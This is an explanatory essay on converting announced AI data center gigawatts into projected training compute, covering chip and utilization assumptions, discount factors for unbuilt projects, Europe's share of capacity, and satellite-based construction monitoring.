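# Discounting announced AI capacity when projecting frontier training compute

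## How an announced gigawatt is converted into training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, so forecasters use it to estimate how fast AI will progress, and some laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold. Future training runs have no records yet, so forecasters start from companies' plans for data centers, the buildings that house AI chips. Companies state these plans in gigawatts of electric power, numbers of chips or dollars. To estimate how large a training run could be in 2028, forecasters have to convert these figures into operations.

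Pledged sites often open late or at a smaller size, and some never open. Forecasters therefore count only part of the *announced capacity*, meaning the data center power or chips that a company has publicly pledged, whether or not building has begun. The share they count is the *discount factor*, so a factor of 0.25 keeps a quarter. A forecast of available compute is an *overcount* if it turns out too high and an *undercount* if it turns out too low. Most argument is about the discount, but converting gigawatts to operations also involves uncertain steps, which can change the forecast as much as a run of cancelled projects would.

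### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. Large training runs take so many that people write the counts as powers of ten, like 10^27, which is a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

Because chips differ widely in speed, forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, an NVIDIA chip that was the standard for AI work in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, sets the unit at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in the *Methodology* for its data center database. That is half the number on NVIDIA's data sheet, which assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Training runs do not use this shortcut.

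The speed also depends on the number format. Numbers stored in fewer bits (binary digits) are less precise but faster to compute with. For one NVIDIA chip, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists 504 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 1,008 trillion at 8 bits and 2,015 trillion at 4 bits. Epoch AI counts in 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs use them.

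Facility power is all the power a data center can draw. One gigawatt (GW) would serve around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment; cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the rest. The AI chips share IT power with ordinary processors, memory and network switches.

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, mostly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

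### The chain of factors

With these units the whole conversion fits on one line:

C = (A × c × s × r) ÷ (F × V × W) × H × U × g × T

The first bracket is the power a forecaster expects to exist on the forecast date. Dividing it by the second bracket gives the number of chips, and the remaining factors convert chips into operations. The right-hand column gives the inputs for an example with no discount.

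| Symbol | Factor | Undiscounted example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Training compute | the result |
| A | Announced facility power | 1 GW |
| c | Chance of completion | 1 |
| s | Share of planned size reached | 1 |
| r | Share ready by the forecast date | 1 |
| F | Facility power divided by IT power | 1.4 |
| V | IT power divided by the power of the AI chips alone | 1.74 |
| W | Rated power of one chip | 1,200 W |
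| H | Peak speed of one chip, 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 operations per second |
| U | Utilization | 0.4 |
| g | Share of the chips given to one run | 1 |
| T | Length of the run | 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds |

The factors are easy to multiply, but a published figure rarely corresponds to just one of them. A forecaster who does not check which factors each figure covers will apply the same discount twice.

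As an invented example of the three factors in the first bracket, suppose 60% of announced projects finish, the finished ones reach 80% of their planned size, and half of that capacity is ready by the forecast date. The product is 0.24. A survey that compares the megawatts operating on the promised date with the megawatts announced would give 0.24 directly, because that ratio already includes cancellation, shrinkage and delay. Taking off another half for delay would give 0.12, half the correct figure. Forecasters can avoid this double counting by checking which quantities a survey compared and setting every factor its ratio already covers to 1.

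A list of projects may also be discounted already. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so its total for planned gigawatts already excludes the weakest projects. Applying a completion rate measured on press releases would discount that total too much.

Dividing by 1.4 in the second bracket is correct only for facility power. Some announcements give IT power instead, which already excludes cooling. If the gigawatt in the example were IT power, the result would be 40% higher. A pledge stated in chips needs no power conversion, but the chip count can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

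Lost time can also be counted twice. NVIDIA's published power budget for a 100 MW site allots 20 MW to facility overhead, 10 MW to losses in the racks and 10 MW to "operational inefficiency" during failures, restarts and the saving of progress, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. A utilization figure averaged over a whole run, restarts included, already accounts for the 10 MW of operational inefficiency. Combining the share of chips with the length of the run can cause the same error. If a laboratory gave one model an average of a tenth of its compute over a year, that tenth already reflects the months when the model was not training, and multiplying it by a 90-day run instead of the full year would subtract those months again.

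When chips are the input in shortest supply, some finished buildings stand partly empty. A survey of operating capacity already reflects this, so a separate discount for scarce chips would count the shortage twice.

### One gigawatt, worked through

The example uses Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before the current Rubin, because Epoch AI derived its power overheads from a Blackwell server. The overheads are factors of 1.53 for the other parts inside the server, 1.14 for IT equipment outside it, and 1.4 for the facility. The first two multiply to the 1.74 in the table, and all three multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips get about 41% of the power the site draws. The figures for the chip's power and speed come from NVIDIA's comparison of its recent generations.

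One gigawatt divided by 1.4 leaves 714 MW of IT power. Dividing that by 1.74 leaves 411 MW for the chips, enough to run about 342,000 of them at 1,200 W each. Their combined peak speed is 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second, or 864,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, they perform 5.3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

That is the undiscounted value of an announced gigawatt. A discount factor of 0.25 reduces it to 1.3 × 10^27, and giving the run only half of the chips halves it again. The share that one run actually gets has to come from the laboratories' own disclosures.

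The choice of chip changes the compute estimate more than anything in the electrical chain. The next table varies only the chip. Rubin's speed comes from NVIDIA's specifications. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives its power at two default settings, 1,800 W for the best performance per watt and 2,300 W for the highest speed.

| Chip | Rated power | Chips in 1 GW | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 per second) | H100e in 1 GW | 90-day run (10^27 operations) |
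|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 700 W | 586,000 | 2.0 | 586,000 | 3.6 |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 342,000 | 5 | 864,000 | 5.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 293,000 | 5 | 741,000 | 4.6 |
| Rubin, lower setting | 1,800 W | 228,000 | 17.5 | 2.0 million | 12.4 |
| Rubin, full power | 2,300 W | 178,000 | 17.5 | 1.6 million | 9.7 |

Blackwell Ultra is lower than Blackwell because NVIDIA raised its power and 4-bit speed but not its 8-bit speed. The Rubin rows are rougher than the others because they use Blackwell's overheads, and a Rubin rack seems to have less overhead. NVIDIA gives 227 kW for a rack of 72 Rubin chips at full power, which is 1.37 times the power of the chips alone, compared with 1.53 times for Blackwell. Using the 1.37 ratio raises the last row from 9.7 to 10.8.

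Announcements seldom name the chip. Epoch AI infers it from the owner's recent purchases, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. This isn't yet possible for sites opening in 2028 or 2029, so forecasters must also predict the chip. A forecaster who assumes 2025 chips for a 2029 campus implicitly discounts its compute by half or more.

The compute a gigawatt yields also depends on the number format used in training. At 16 bits, a gigawatt of Blackwell yields 2.7 × 10^27 operations and a gigawatt of Rubin (at 1,800 W) yields 2.8 × 10^27, practically the same. At 4 bits, Blackwell yields 10.6 × 10^27 and Rubin 24.8 × 10^27. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so 16-bit speed grew about 1.6-fold over Blackwell while speed in the shorter formats grew 3.5-fold. Rubin's advantage per gigawatt therefore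 exists only for developers who train in short formats. The conversion to H100-equivalents also depends on the format, since a Rubin chip equals nearly nine H100s at 8 bits and about four at 16.

### How far 40% can be trusted

A common assumption is that training runs at 40% of peak speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), the compute supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses this figure throughout. It is reasonable but somewhat high relative to 16-bit peak speed, and the measurements do not support it relative to 8-bit peak speed, which the example uses.

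*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, gives the most useful figures for how much of a chip's peak speed is reached in training. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. This saves arithmetic but requires the chips to exchange data, which can take up to 60% of the training time without tuning. Training DeepSeek-V3, a large open model of this type, on 256 Blackwell chips, the engineers reached 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip in 8-bit format, or 21% of peak. In 16-bit format they reached 857 trillion, about 34% of the lower 16-bit peak. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit therefore raised the measured speed by only 22%, although it doubled the peak speed. Blackwell Ultra chips did slightly better, reaching 25% of their 8-bit peak.

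These are tuned benchmarks on small clusters, with the work forced to spread evenly over the sub-networks. A real run lasting months, on a thousand times as many chips, would probably do worse, although a model with fewer and larger sub-networks could do better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on Blackwell Ultra chips that reached 21% of the *16-bit* peak while running steadily, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. These percentages exclude about 2% of the model's arithmetic and all calculations repeated to save memory, so the hardware was busier than they suggest, but only the useful operations count toward training compute.

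Using NVIDIA's measured Blackwell speed in the example lowers the result from 5.3 × 10^27 to 2.8 × 10^27 operations. The Beam rate gives about 0.9 × 10^27 on a gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra. Forecasters who quote the round figure of 5 × 10^27 should treat it as close to a ceiling for this generation. They should also say which peak the 40% refers to, because 40% of one peak is twice as many operations as 40% of the other.

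Rubin has no comparable public record yet, but NVIDIA projects that it will train a very large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell needs. If Blackwell runs at the benchmark speed above in that comparison, each Rubin chip would manage about 4.2 × 10^15 operations per second, or 24% of its 8-bit peak. A gigawatt of Rubin chips would then deliver about 7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, rather than the 12 × 10^27 implied by 40% utilization. Even this vendor projection points to utilization closer to 25% than 40%.

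### Other conversions in circulation

NVIDIA's own shortcut is 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 MW, or 400,000 per gigawatt, compared with at most 228,000 in the table above. The shortcut already includes the overheads, so dividing it by 1.4 and 1.74 would count them twice, but it also assumes favourable conditions. NVIDIA describes the underlying case as illustrative and for inference (running finished models for users), with a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.1 and software that shifts unused power between racks. The software and site design allow up to 40% more chips than the same site could hold at full power.

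The 400,000 figure has some basis, because a chip's rated power is set for planning and can exceed what the chip draws. A site that packs chips by actual draw will therefore fit more of them. But training leaves less slack than inference, and NVIDIA itself expects sites that begin with heavy training to install fewer racks at first, so 400,000 is too high for a training forecast. At 40% utilization, it would imply 22 × 10^27 operations per gigawatt, about four times the Blackwell example.

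Estimates of the facility ratio also differ, but by less. Epoch AI uses 1.4 by default and 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings are more efficient. NVIDIA claims 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. Lowering the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2 raises the example from 5.3 × 10^27 to 6.2 × 10^27. That difference matters for a named site, but it is small compared with the effect of chip choice or utilization.

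Dean skips the step-by-step conversion and assumes a total data center power per H100e, averaging 750 W for 2025 and 700 W for 2026. At 700 W, a gigawatt holds 1.4 million H100e. The Blackwell example implies 1,157 W, and the world's installed chips provide another rough check. Epoch AI put the chips delivered by late 2025 at about 15 million H100e, and its *AI energy use* puts AI data center capacity in the last quarter of that year at about 30 GW. That is 2,000 W per H100e, more than double Dean's figure. The 2,000 W is only a rough figure, because the two estimates were made separately and the installed base includes older chips that use more power per H100e. Dean's projected stock for the end of 2025, 18 million H100e, was not far from Epoch AI's estimate, but the projected power, 15 GW, was half of Epoch AI's. Using Dean's power per H100e to convert announced gigawatts into chips would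 therefore have overcounted the chips.

### What the discount should multiply

A discount factor is a judgment about things that do not exist yet. Applied to a total that includes working data centers, it throws away capacity that anyone can go and look at. The formula that avoids this is

expected stock = installed stock + discount factor × announced additions

where the stock is all the AI chips installed at a given date, for a company, a country or the world.

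For a young project, it makes little difference whether the discount applies to all the announced capacity or only to the part not yet operating. Stargate, the $500 billion data center program for OpenAI, had 0.3 GW operating in Abilene, Texas, when Epoch AI compared that figure with the more than 9 GW projected for 2029. Multiplying the full 9 GW by a discount factor of 0.25 gives 2.25 GW. Discounting only the 8.7 GW not yet operating and adding the 0.3 GW gives about 2.5 GW.

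Estimates of world capacity depend greatly on whether the discount applies to the total or only to additions. About 30 GW was running in late 2025. If companies had announced another 60 GW, a figure chosen for illustration, counting a quarter of the 90 GW total would give 22.5 GW, less than was already running. Counting all of the installed capacity and a quarter of the additions would give 45 GW.

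Installed and new gigawatts need separate conversions, because the new capacity will hold newer chips that deliver more compute per watt. The 30 GW already installed correspond to about 15 million H100e. If the 15 GW left after the discount hold Rubin chips at the 1,800 W setting, they add another 30 million, so a 50% increase in power triples compute. Converting the combined 45 GW at the old rate would give under 23 million H100e rather than 45 million.

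The installed stock also reduces the effect of errors in the discount factor. In the same illustration, raising the factor from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise the forecast from 45 million to 75 million H100e, so doubling the factor increases the forecast by two-thirds. A forecast for a single planned campus includes no installed stock, so any error in the discount factor changes the projected size of the training run by the same proportion.

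## What surveys of announced projects show about how many are built

Some forecasts hardly discount announcements. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, adds up the known and announced AI data centers of 10 MW or more in Europe. The total is about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, and the forecast assumes that developers will build most of it. Its world total for 2031, about 370 GW, is based on growth rates and the limits of chip production rather than a list of sites. Europe would then have a little over 5% of the world's AI data center power, roughly its share today.

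Europe 2031 acknowledges that some of the announced sites may never open. But its database also leaves out plans that are still private, projects that its compilers overlooked, and ordinary cloud data centers that house some AI chips. Counting sites that never open overstates capacity, while these omissions understate it, so on this argument the two errors partly cancel out. Europe 2031 doesn't estimate the size of either error.

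About 19 of the 21 GW do not exist yet. If half of that is never built, sites missing from the database would have to supply 9.5 GW to make up the difference. Omissions that large do happen. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, raised its forecast of US data center capacity in 2030 by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to another 101 GW that developers announced in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers only 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

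Europe 2031 probably misses less than that. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly American ones that opened in 2024 or later, whereas the European database includes sites as small as 10 MW and draws on local newspapers as well as Epoch AI's data. The missing gigawatts would have to come mainly from plans that are not yet public, and those have little time left to be built. In the US, BloombergNEF puts the average development time at 5.3 years for hyperscalers (here Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) and 8.4 years for everyone else. At that pace, a site first planned in 2027 opens in 2032 at the earliest. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*, with data up to 2025, reports only 2.9 GW under construction for all uses, including AI, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, against 17 GW in the Americas. Unannounced projects will surely make up for some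 of the failures, but if most announced projects fail, it would take a very large number of unannounced ones to replace them all.

### Uptime's 25% rule

The most widely quoted discount comes from Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the data center certification body Uptime Institute. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 publicly announced campuses, proposed from 2021 to 2025, that would each draw more than 100 MW and together draw 306 GW. Uptime expects developers to build half of them, and half of those built to reach their planned power. Multiplying the two fractions gives a discount factor of 0.25, which leaves about 77 GW.

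The evidence for the first half is the status of the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024:

| Status | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Early phases running | 12% |
| In planning or development, nothing running yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Cancelled | 3% |

The first two rows add up to 49%, which is Uptime's "half". Very few of the rest have formally ended. Sergent (2026), in *Mapped*, reports a similar pattern in the research firm Cleanview's list of more than 3,000 US data centers, of which 45 have been cancelled and about 450 have no completion date. Projects stall more often than they are cancelled, so a forecaster who excluded only cancelled projects would keep nearly all of them. Uptime's analyst John O'Brien told Robb (2026), in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, the usual reasons: tenants who have committed only conditionally, no firm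 power contract, trouble with permits, equipment or financing, and local opposition.

Less evidence supports the second half of the rule. Only 12% of the older proposals have early phases running, so hardly any campus has had time to show what size it will finally reach. The 25% figure also seems low. If half of the surviving projects reach their full planned power, the other half presumably reach some of theirs. If that other half averages 50%, the share of planned power kept is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 37.5%. The 25% is right only if the projects that fall short contribute nothing, or if Uptime means that surviving projects will average half their planned size.

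Uptime also describes the 25% as power that will be "actively utilized", which could mean power drawn rather than capacity built. In separately estimating electricity consumption, Uptime assumes that data centers use 50% to 80% of their capacity, partly because some halls are empty. If the 25% already accounts for some of this unused capacity, it needs no further discount for empty halls.

A larger problem is that the table's status figures omit the projects that now matter most. The 127 proposals from 2025 make up 181 of the 306 GW and average 1.4 GW each, compared with 0.5 GW for the older ones. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) adds 84 proposals from the first half of 2026. A rule based on half-gigawatt campuses may be too generous to this newer group. The seven largest campuses on Uptime's list plan 45 GW of their own off-grid power. One of them, the 5 GW Data City project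 in Laredo, Texas, was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) found little on the developer's website beyond a contact button and no sign of construction in satellite images of the site.

However, the rule may be too harsh on older proposals. If a developer outside the big four takes 8.4 years, a campus it began planning in 2021 isn't due until 2029. Some of the 48% are probably still in progress rather than abandoned. This doesn't affect a forecast for 2028, because late campuses would add no capacity by then, but it could change a forecast for 2035 a lot.

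### Other estimates

Aurora Energy Research, a power market consultancy, sorts projects by who is behind them. Its list of 277 GW, as Miller (2026), in *Data Centers and Power*, reports it, has three groups:

- 145 GW from newcomers that have never operated a data center
- 51 GW from "aggressive scalers", whose plans are 10 to 500 times their operating capacity
- 81 GW from "proven operators", whose plans are less than 10 times their operating capacity

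In Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem*, Aurora's Oliver Kerr suggests considering a developer's record when discounting its opening dates. Counting only proven operators' projects would keep 29% of the announced pipeline, and including all those from aggressive scalers would raise that to 48%. These shares are not completion rates for any group. Newcomers would need more than $6 trillion to build and equip everything they have planned.

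Two estimates from late 2026 put data-center buildout at about a third of announced capacity. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reports a figure drawn from thousands of planned US facilities, but does not identify who produced the figure or how. In November the investment research firm Bernstein applied a credibility discount that kept 199 GW of the 586 GW announced, or 34%. The two estimates may rest on the same projects, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

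Other analysts are more optimistic. In *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), TechInsights reports more than 200 GW announced worldwide and expects more than 100 GW to open within five years, which implies a factor of about a half. That factor could prove low, because *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 GW of additions in 2027 alone. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks individual sites and bases its estimates on construction rather than announcements.

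### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement over the size of the data center pipeline is about which projects to count. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists known US projects totaling only 45 GW of IT power. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* puts US projects with signed construction or electricity agreements at 183 GW, and those still looking for power at roughly 600 GW. Kerr puts the total North American pipeline at 780 GW, but Miller warns that speculative and duplicate requests for power inflate that figure.

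If developers eventually open 70 GW, that would be 38% of a 183 GW list, 25% of a 277 GW list and 9% of a 780 GW list. Each discount factor is correct only for its own list, so forecasters should always state which list a factor came from.

The estimates also treat delay differently. Uptime's stalled half includes both late projects and ones that will never be built, while the 35% is the share that gets built at all. EconoTimes reports the 35% alongside a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule. The two are compatible only because the Goldman Sachs estimate covers projects due soon, which tend to be further along. For the same set of projects, the share finished on time could not exceed the share ever built.

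The research firm Sightline Climate has measured delays among projects close to their opening date. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), 26% of the 110 large projects due to open in 2025 were late. TechSpot reports the 26% as a share of capacity and adds that another 10% had its commercial start pushed back. The on-time share was therefore 74%, or 64% if that 10% is counted as late. For 2026, Sightline expected 30% to 50% of projects to be late, because only 5 of the 16 GW due that year were under construction.

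Some news outlets turned that forecast into a claim that half of US data centers had been cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list overrepresents large public announcements by inexperienced developers, and that the two biggest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. If they are right, the true rate of delay is lower than Sightline's estimate. But the criticism applies equally to Uptime's list, and probably to any other list compiled from press releases.

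None of these figures covers AI data centers alone, and nobody seems to have published separate completion rates for them. Uptime's rule covers all giant data centers, and AI accounts for a little under 60% of the power proposed in 2025. The right discount for AI could be heavier, because AI campuses are larger and more often depend on untested off-grid power, or lighter, because they have the strongest demand and the richest customers.

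Except for Sightline's 2025 result, every figure here is a judgment about projects whose outcome is still unknown. Gas power plants have a longer record. Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* reports that 31% of the US gas plants proposed between 2000 and 2023 reached commercial operation. Like data centers, gas plants need land, permits, heavy equipment, a grid connection or fuel supply, and a lot of borrowed money. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a factor between 0.25 and 0.35 is ordinary for energy-intensive projects at the proposal stage.

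### Europe's share, recomputed

Applying the discount only to capacity that does not exist yet reduces 19 GW of Europe's capacity and leaves unchanged the other 2 GW, which Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026.

| Discount factor | Kept from the 19 GW | Europe in 2031 | Share of 370 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 19 GW | 21 GW | 5.7% |
| 0.35 | 6.7 GW | 8.7 GW | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 4.8 GW | 6.8 GW | 1.8% |

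Europe's share falls by more than half. Projects missing from the database would have to supply 12 to 14 GW to restore the original 21 GW, roughly two to three times what the announced ones deliver. A correction as large as BloombergNEF's 52% for the US would raise Europe to only 10 to 13 GW, or 2.8% to 3.6% of the world total. There could be several such corrections before 2031, but the projects added in later ones would have less time to become working data centers.

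The new shares are also flawed, however, because they discount Europe's announcements but not the world total. Europe 2031 keeps that total fixed because chip makers are already producing close to their limit, so chips that do not go to Europe will go elsewhere. But those chips will need buildings too. Growing from the roughly 30 GW in operation at the start of 2026 to 370 GW takes another 340 GW, and Uptime's worldwide list of proposed projects adds up to only 306 GW. Even if every proposal succeeded, the world would still need sites that were not on the list in January 2026. It seems unfair to let other regions fill the gap with future projects and allow Europe none.

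Applying the same discount to Europe and the rest of the world changes the answer. Adding a quarter of Uptime's 306 GW to the 30 GW already running gives a world total of about 107 GW, of which Europe's 6.8 GW would be 6.3%. The comparison is crude because Uptime's list includes data centers that are not for AI and omits those under 100 MW. Still, it shows that the discount affects Europe's gigawatts far more than its share. Europe's share drops to 2% only if its projects fail while those elsewhere succeed, or if other regions announce and build new ones much faster. The second is quite possible, because North America accounts for 80% of the power in Uptime's 2025 proposals.

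### Why hyperscalers may deserve a lighter discount

An average over all developers includes many first-time builders. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center were behind 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 projects total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also planning projects much larger than any they have built. Among the 100 projects, the typical ratio of a project's planned size to the largest its developer had already built rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 by the end of 2025.

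An average completion rate can be far too low for the proven operators among Aurora's groups. Suppose, using invented rates, that newcomers complete 10% of their plans and aggressive scalers 20%. Proven operators would then have to complete 55% of theirs for the overall factor to be 0.25, or 89% for it to be 0.35. Applying 0.25 to a proven operator's campus would count less than half of the right amount in the first case, and less than a third in the second.

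Hyperscalers are also faster, mainly before construction starts. BloombergNEF puts their preconstruction phase at 3 years, compared with 5.7 for other developers. Construction then takes 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 for the others. Who the developer is therefore matters most for sites where construction hasn't started, which make up most of the sites in a survey of announcements.

According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. The forecast could be stable and still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the model behind it. But the firm checks each site by satellite, so it would probably have noticed if many of the hyperscaler projects due that year were failing.

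Hyperscalers buy land in several places, and when a county turns hostile they quietly withdraw and build elsewhere. Discounting each of their sites separately is therefore misleading, because losing a site need not reduce their total capacity. A newcomer with only one site has nowhere else to put its chips. This difference could matter more after the November 2026 elections, which put 191 GW of planned US capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to one estimate in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

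The lighter discount applies only to capacity that hyperscalers build themselves. About 80% of the power proposed in 2025 belongs to colocation companies, which build data centers and rent out the space, often to hyperscalers. When a hyperscaler's announced capacity is in a rented building, the discount should reflect the landlord's record of completing projects.

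## What construction monitoring shows about progress and delay

Satellite images show which announced data centers are being built, whereas a list of announcements can count a press release and a half-finished building equally. Epoch AI and several commercial firms photograph sites repeatedly, date each stage of the work and estimate how much power the installed equipment can support. Their records show that once construction starts, AI data centers are delayed much less than surveys of announcements suggest.

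### How images and permits reveal a site's power

An AI data center looks like a warehouse or factory from above, except for the large cooling units beside the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, available about every three days, are sharp enough to show land clearing and finished roofs. Epoch AI buys sharper images, in which a pixel covers 30 cm or less, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

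Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. Multiplying by the number of units gives the site's cooling capacity, and dividing that by a small overhead factor for the heat from lighting and power supplies gives IT power. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to almost the same figure.

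Permits also show what the developer intends to build. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application lists the generators and often includes blueprints. Developers used to install enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer. Texas filings give a construction completion date for each building, and Epoch AI adds six months to that date for installing and testing the equipment.

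A finished building without power looks the same in ordinary images as one in use, but infrared cameras can help distinguish them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a campus in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta keeps some of its chips in weatherproof tents. In August 2026, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of six finished tents, while about 69% of the turbine capacity at the adjacent gas plant was running. Both observations indicate that roughly two-thirds of that group of tents was in use.

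### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that range is about 710 to 1,400 MW. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model's estimates with other figures, such as chip counts, the estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures. But Epoch AI tuned the model using those comparisons, so errors at new sites could be larger.

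A later stock market filing by SpaceX provides a check on estimates based on cooling equipment. It gives the server power of Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). With network equipment included, the filing implies 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The estimate from cooling equipment was about 850 MW, only 10% lower.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Independent errors at single sites would mostly cancel in a total over a hundred sites, but an error in the cooling model would not, because it would affect every site with that type of equipment.

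The 1.4 also applies only to power. Because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chips as well, its compute estimates are less certain.

### A yes-or-no discount

Epoch AI counts a planned site's full capacity if construction has started and completion looks likely, and otherwise excludes the site. Uptime's 25% rule instead counts a quarter of all announced capacity, without identifying which projects make up that quarter.

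The yes-or-no rule works well for the next year or two. A large campus that has not broken ground will rarely provide much compute next year, so leaving it out barely changes the projection. The rule fails for later years because developers still have time to start sites that are not in the database. Epoch AI says most of its coverage extends no more than two to three years ahead.

Globaia (2026) publishes a month-by-month version of the database that shows where this limit falls. It interpolates between Epoch AI's dated entries, so figures for single months are approximate. In the September 2026 version, the tracked sites add 12.3 GW of IT power during 2027, 4.2 GW during 2028 and less than 0.1 GW during 2029. The 2029 figure is so low because most of the sites that will open that year have not yet reached the stage at which Epoch AI counts them. Forecasts for 2029 and later therefore need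 a different method, such as a discounted list of announcements or a projection of chip production.

### What the database misses

The database is incomplete even for working data centers. Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage for December 3, 2026 at 46%, with an interval of 30% to 79%, by comparing the compute at the listed sites with the total in its chip sales database. The world total is therefore probably about 2.2 times what the database shows, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times.

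Small sites and sites from before 2024 account for part of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a US site needs roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size to be included, and smaller ones are harder to find. Outside the US, many local governments don't publish permits. The standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the cooling model can't be used on it.

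The totals in Epoch AI's data center database overstate construction if read as a time series, because much of their growth came from adding sites that already existed. When the database launched in November 2025, it had 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November Epoch AI counted 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. To measure construction, a forecaster should follow the same group of sites over time.

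The database can overcount too. In June 2026 Epoch AI credited Prometheus, then listed as the world's largest AI data center, with 760,000 H100e as of late May. The October version gives 419,000 for the same date, which makes the first figure 80% too high. Several tents that looked finished were not yet running.

### How many projects run late

Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. It based this estimate on a list of 777 data centers of more than 50 MW, announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling 16 GW, were due in 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026). Construction had not begun on 11 GW of that capacity, which had passed no milestone beyond the announcement.

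These figures are hard to reconcile. If 30% to 50% of the capacity is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time. Only 5 GW of that was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to come from projects that had not started, even though Sightline estimates that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Either Sightline was too optimistic in its forecast, or it had missed a lot of construction already under way.

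The evidence suggests that Sightline's list misses some construction. SemiAnalysis considers Sightline's count of expected US capacity wrong by multiples. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's figure of almost 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which monitors sites by satellite, puts that year's additions in the US alone at about 11 GW. Part of the difference may arise because Sightline's list excludes projects announced before 2024.

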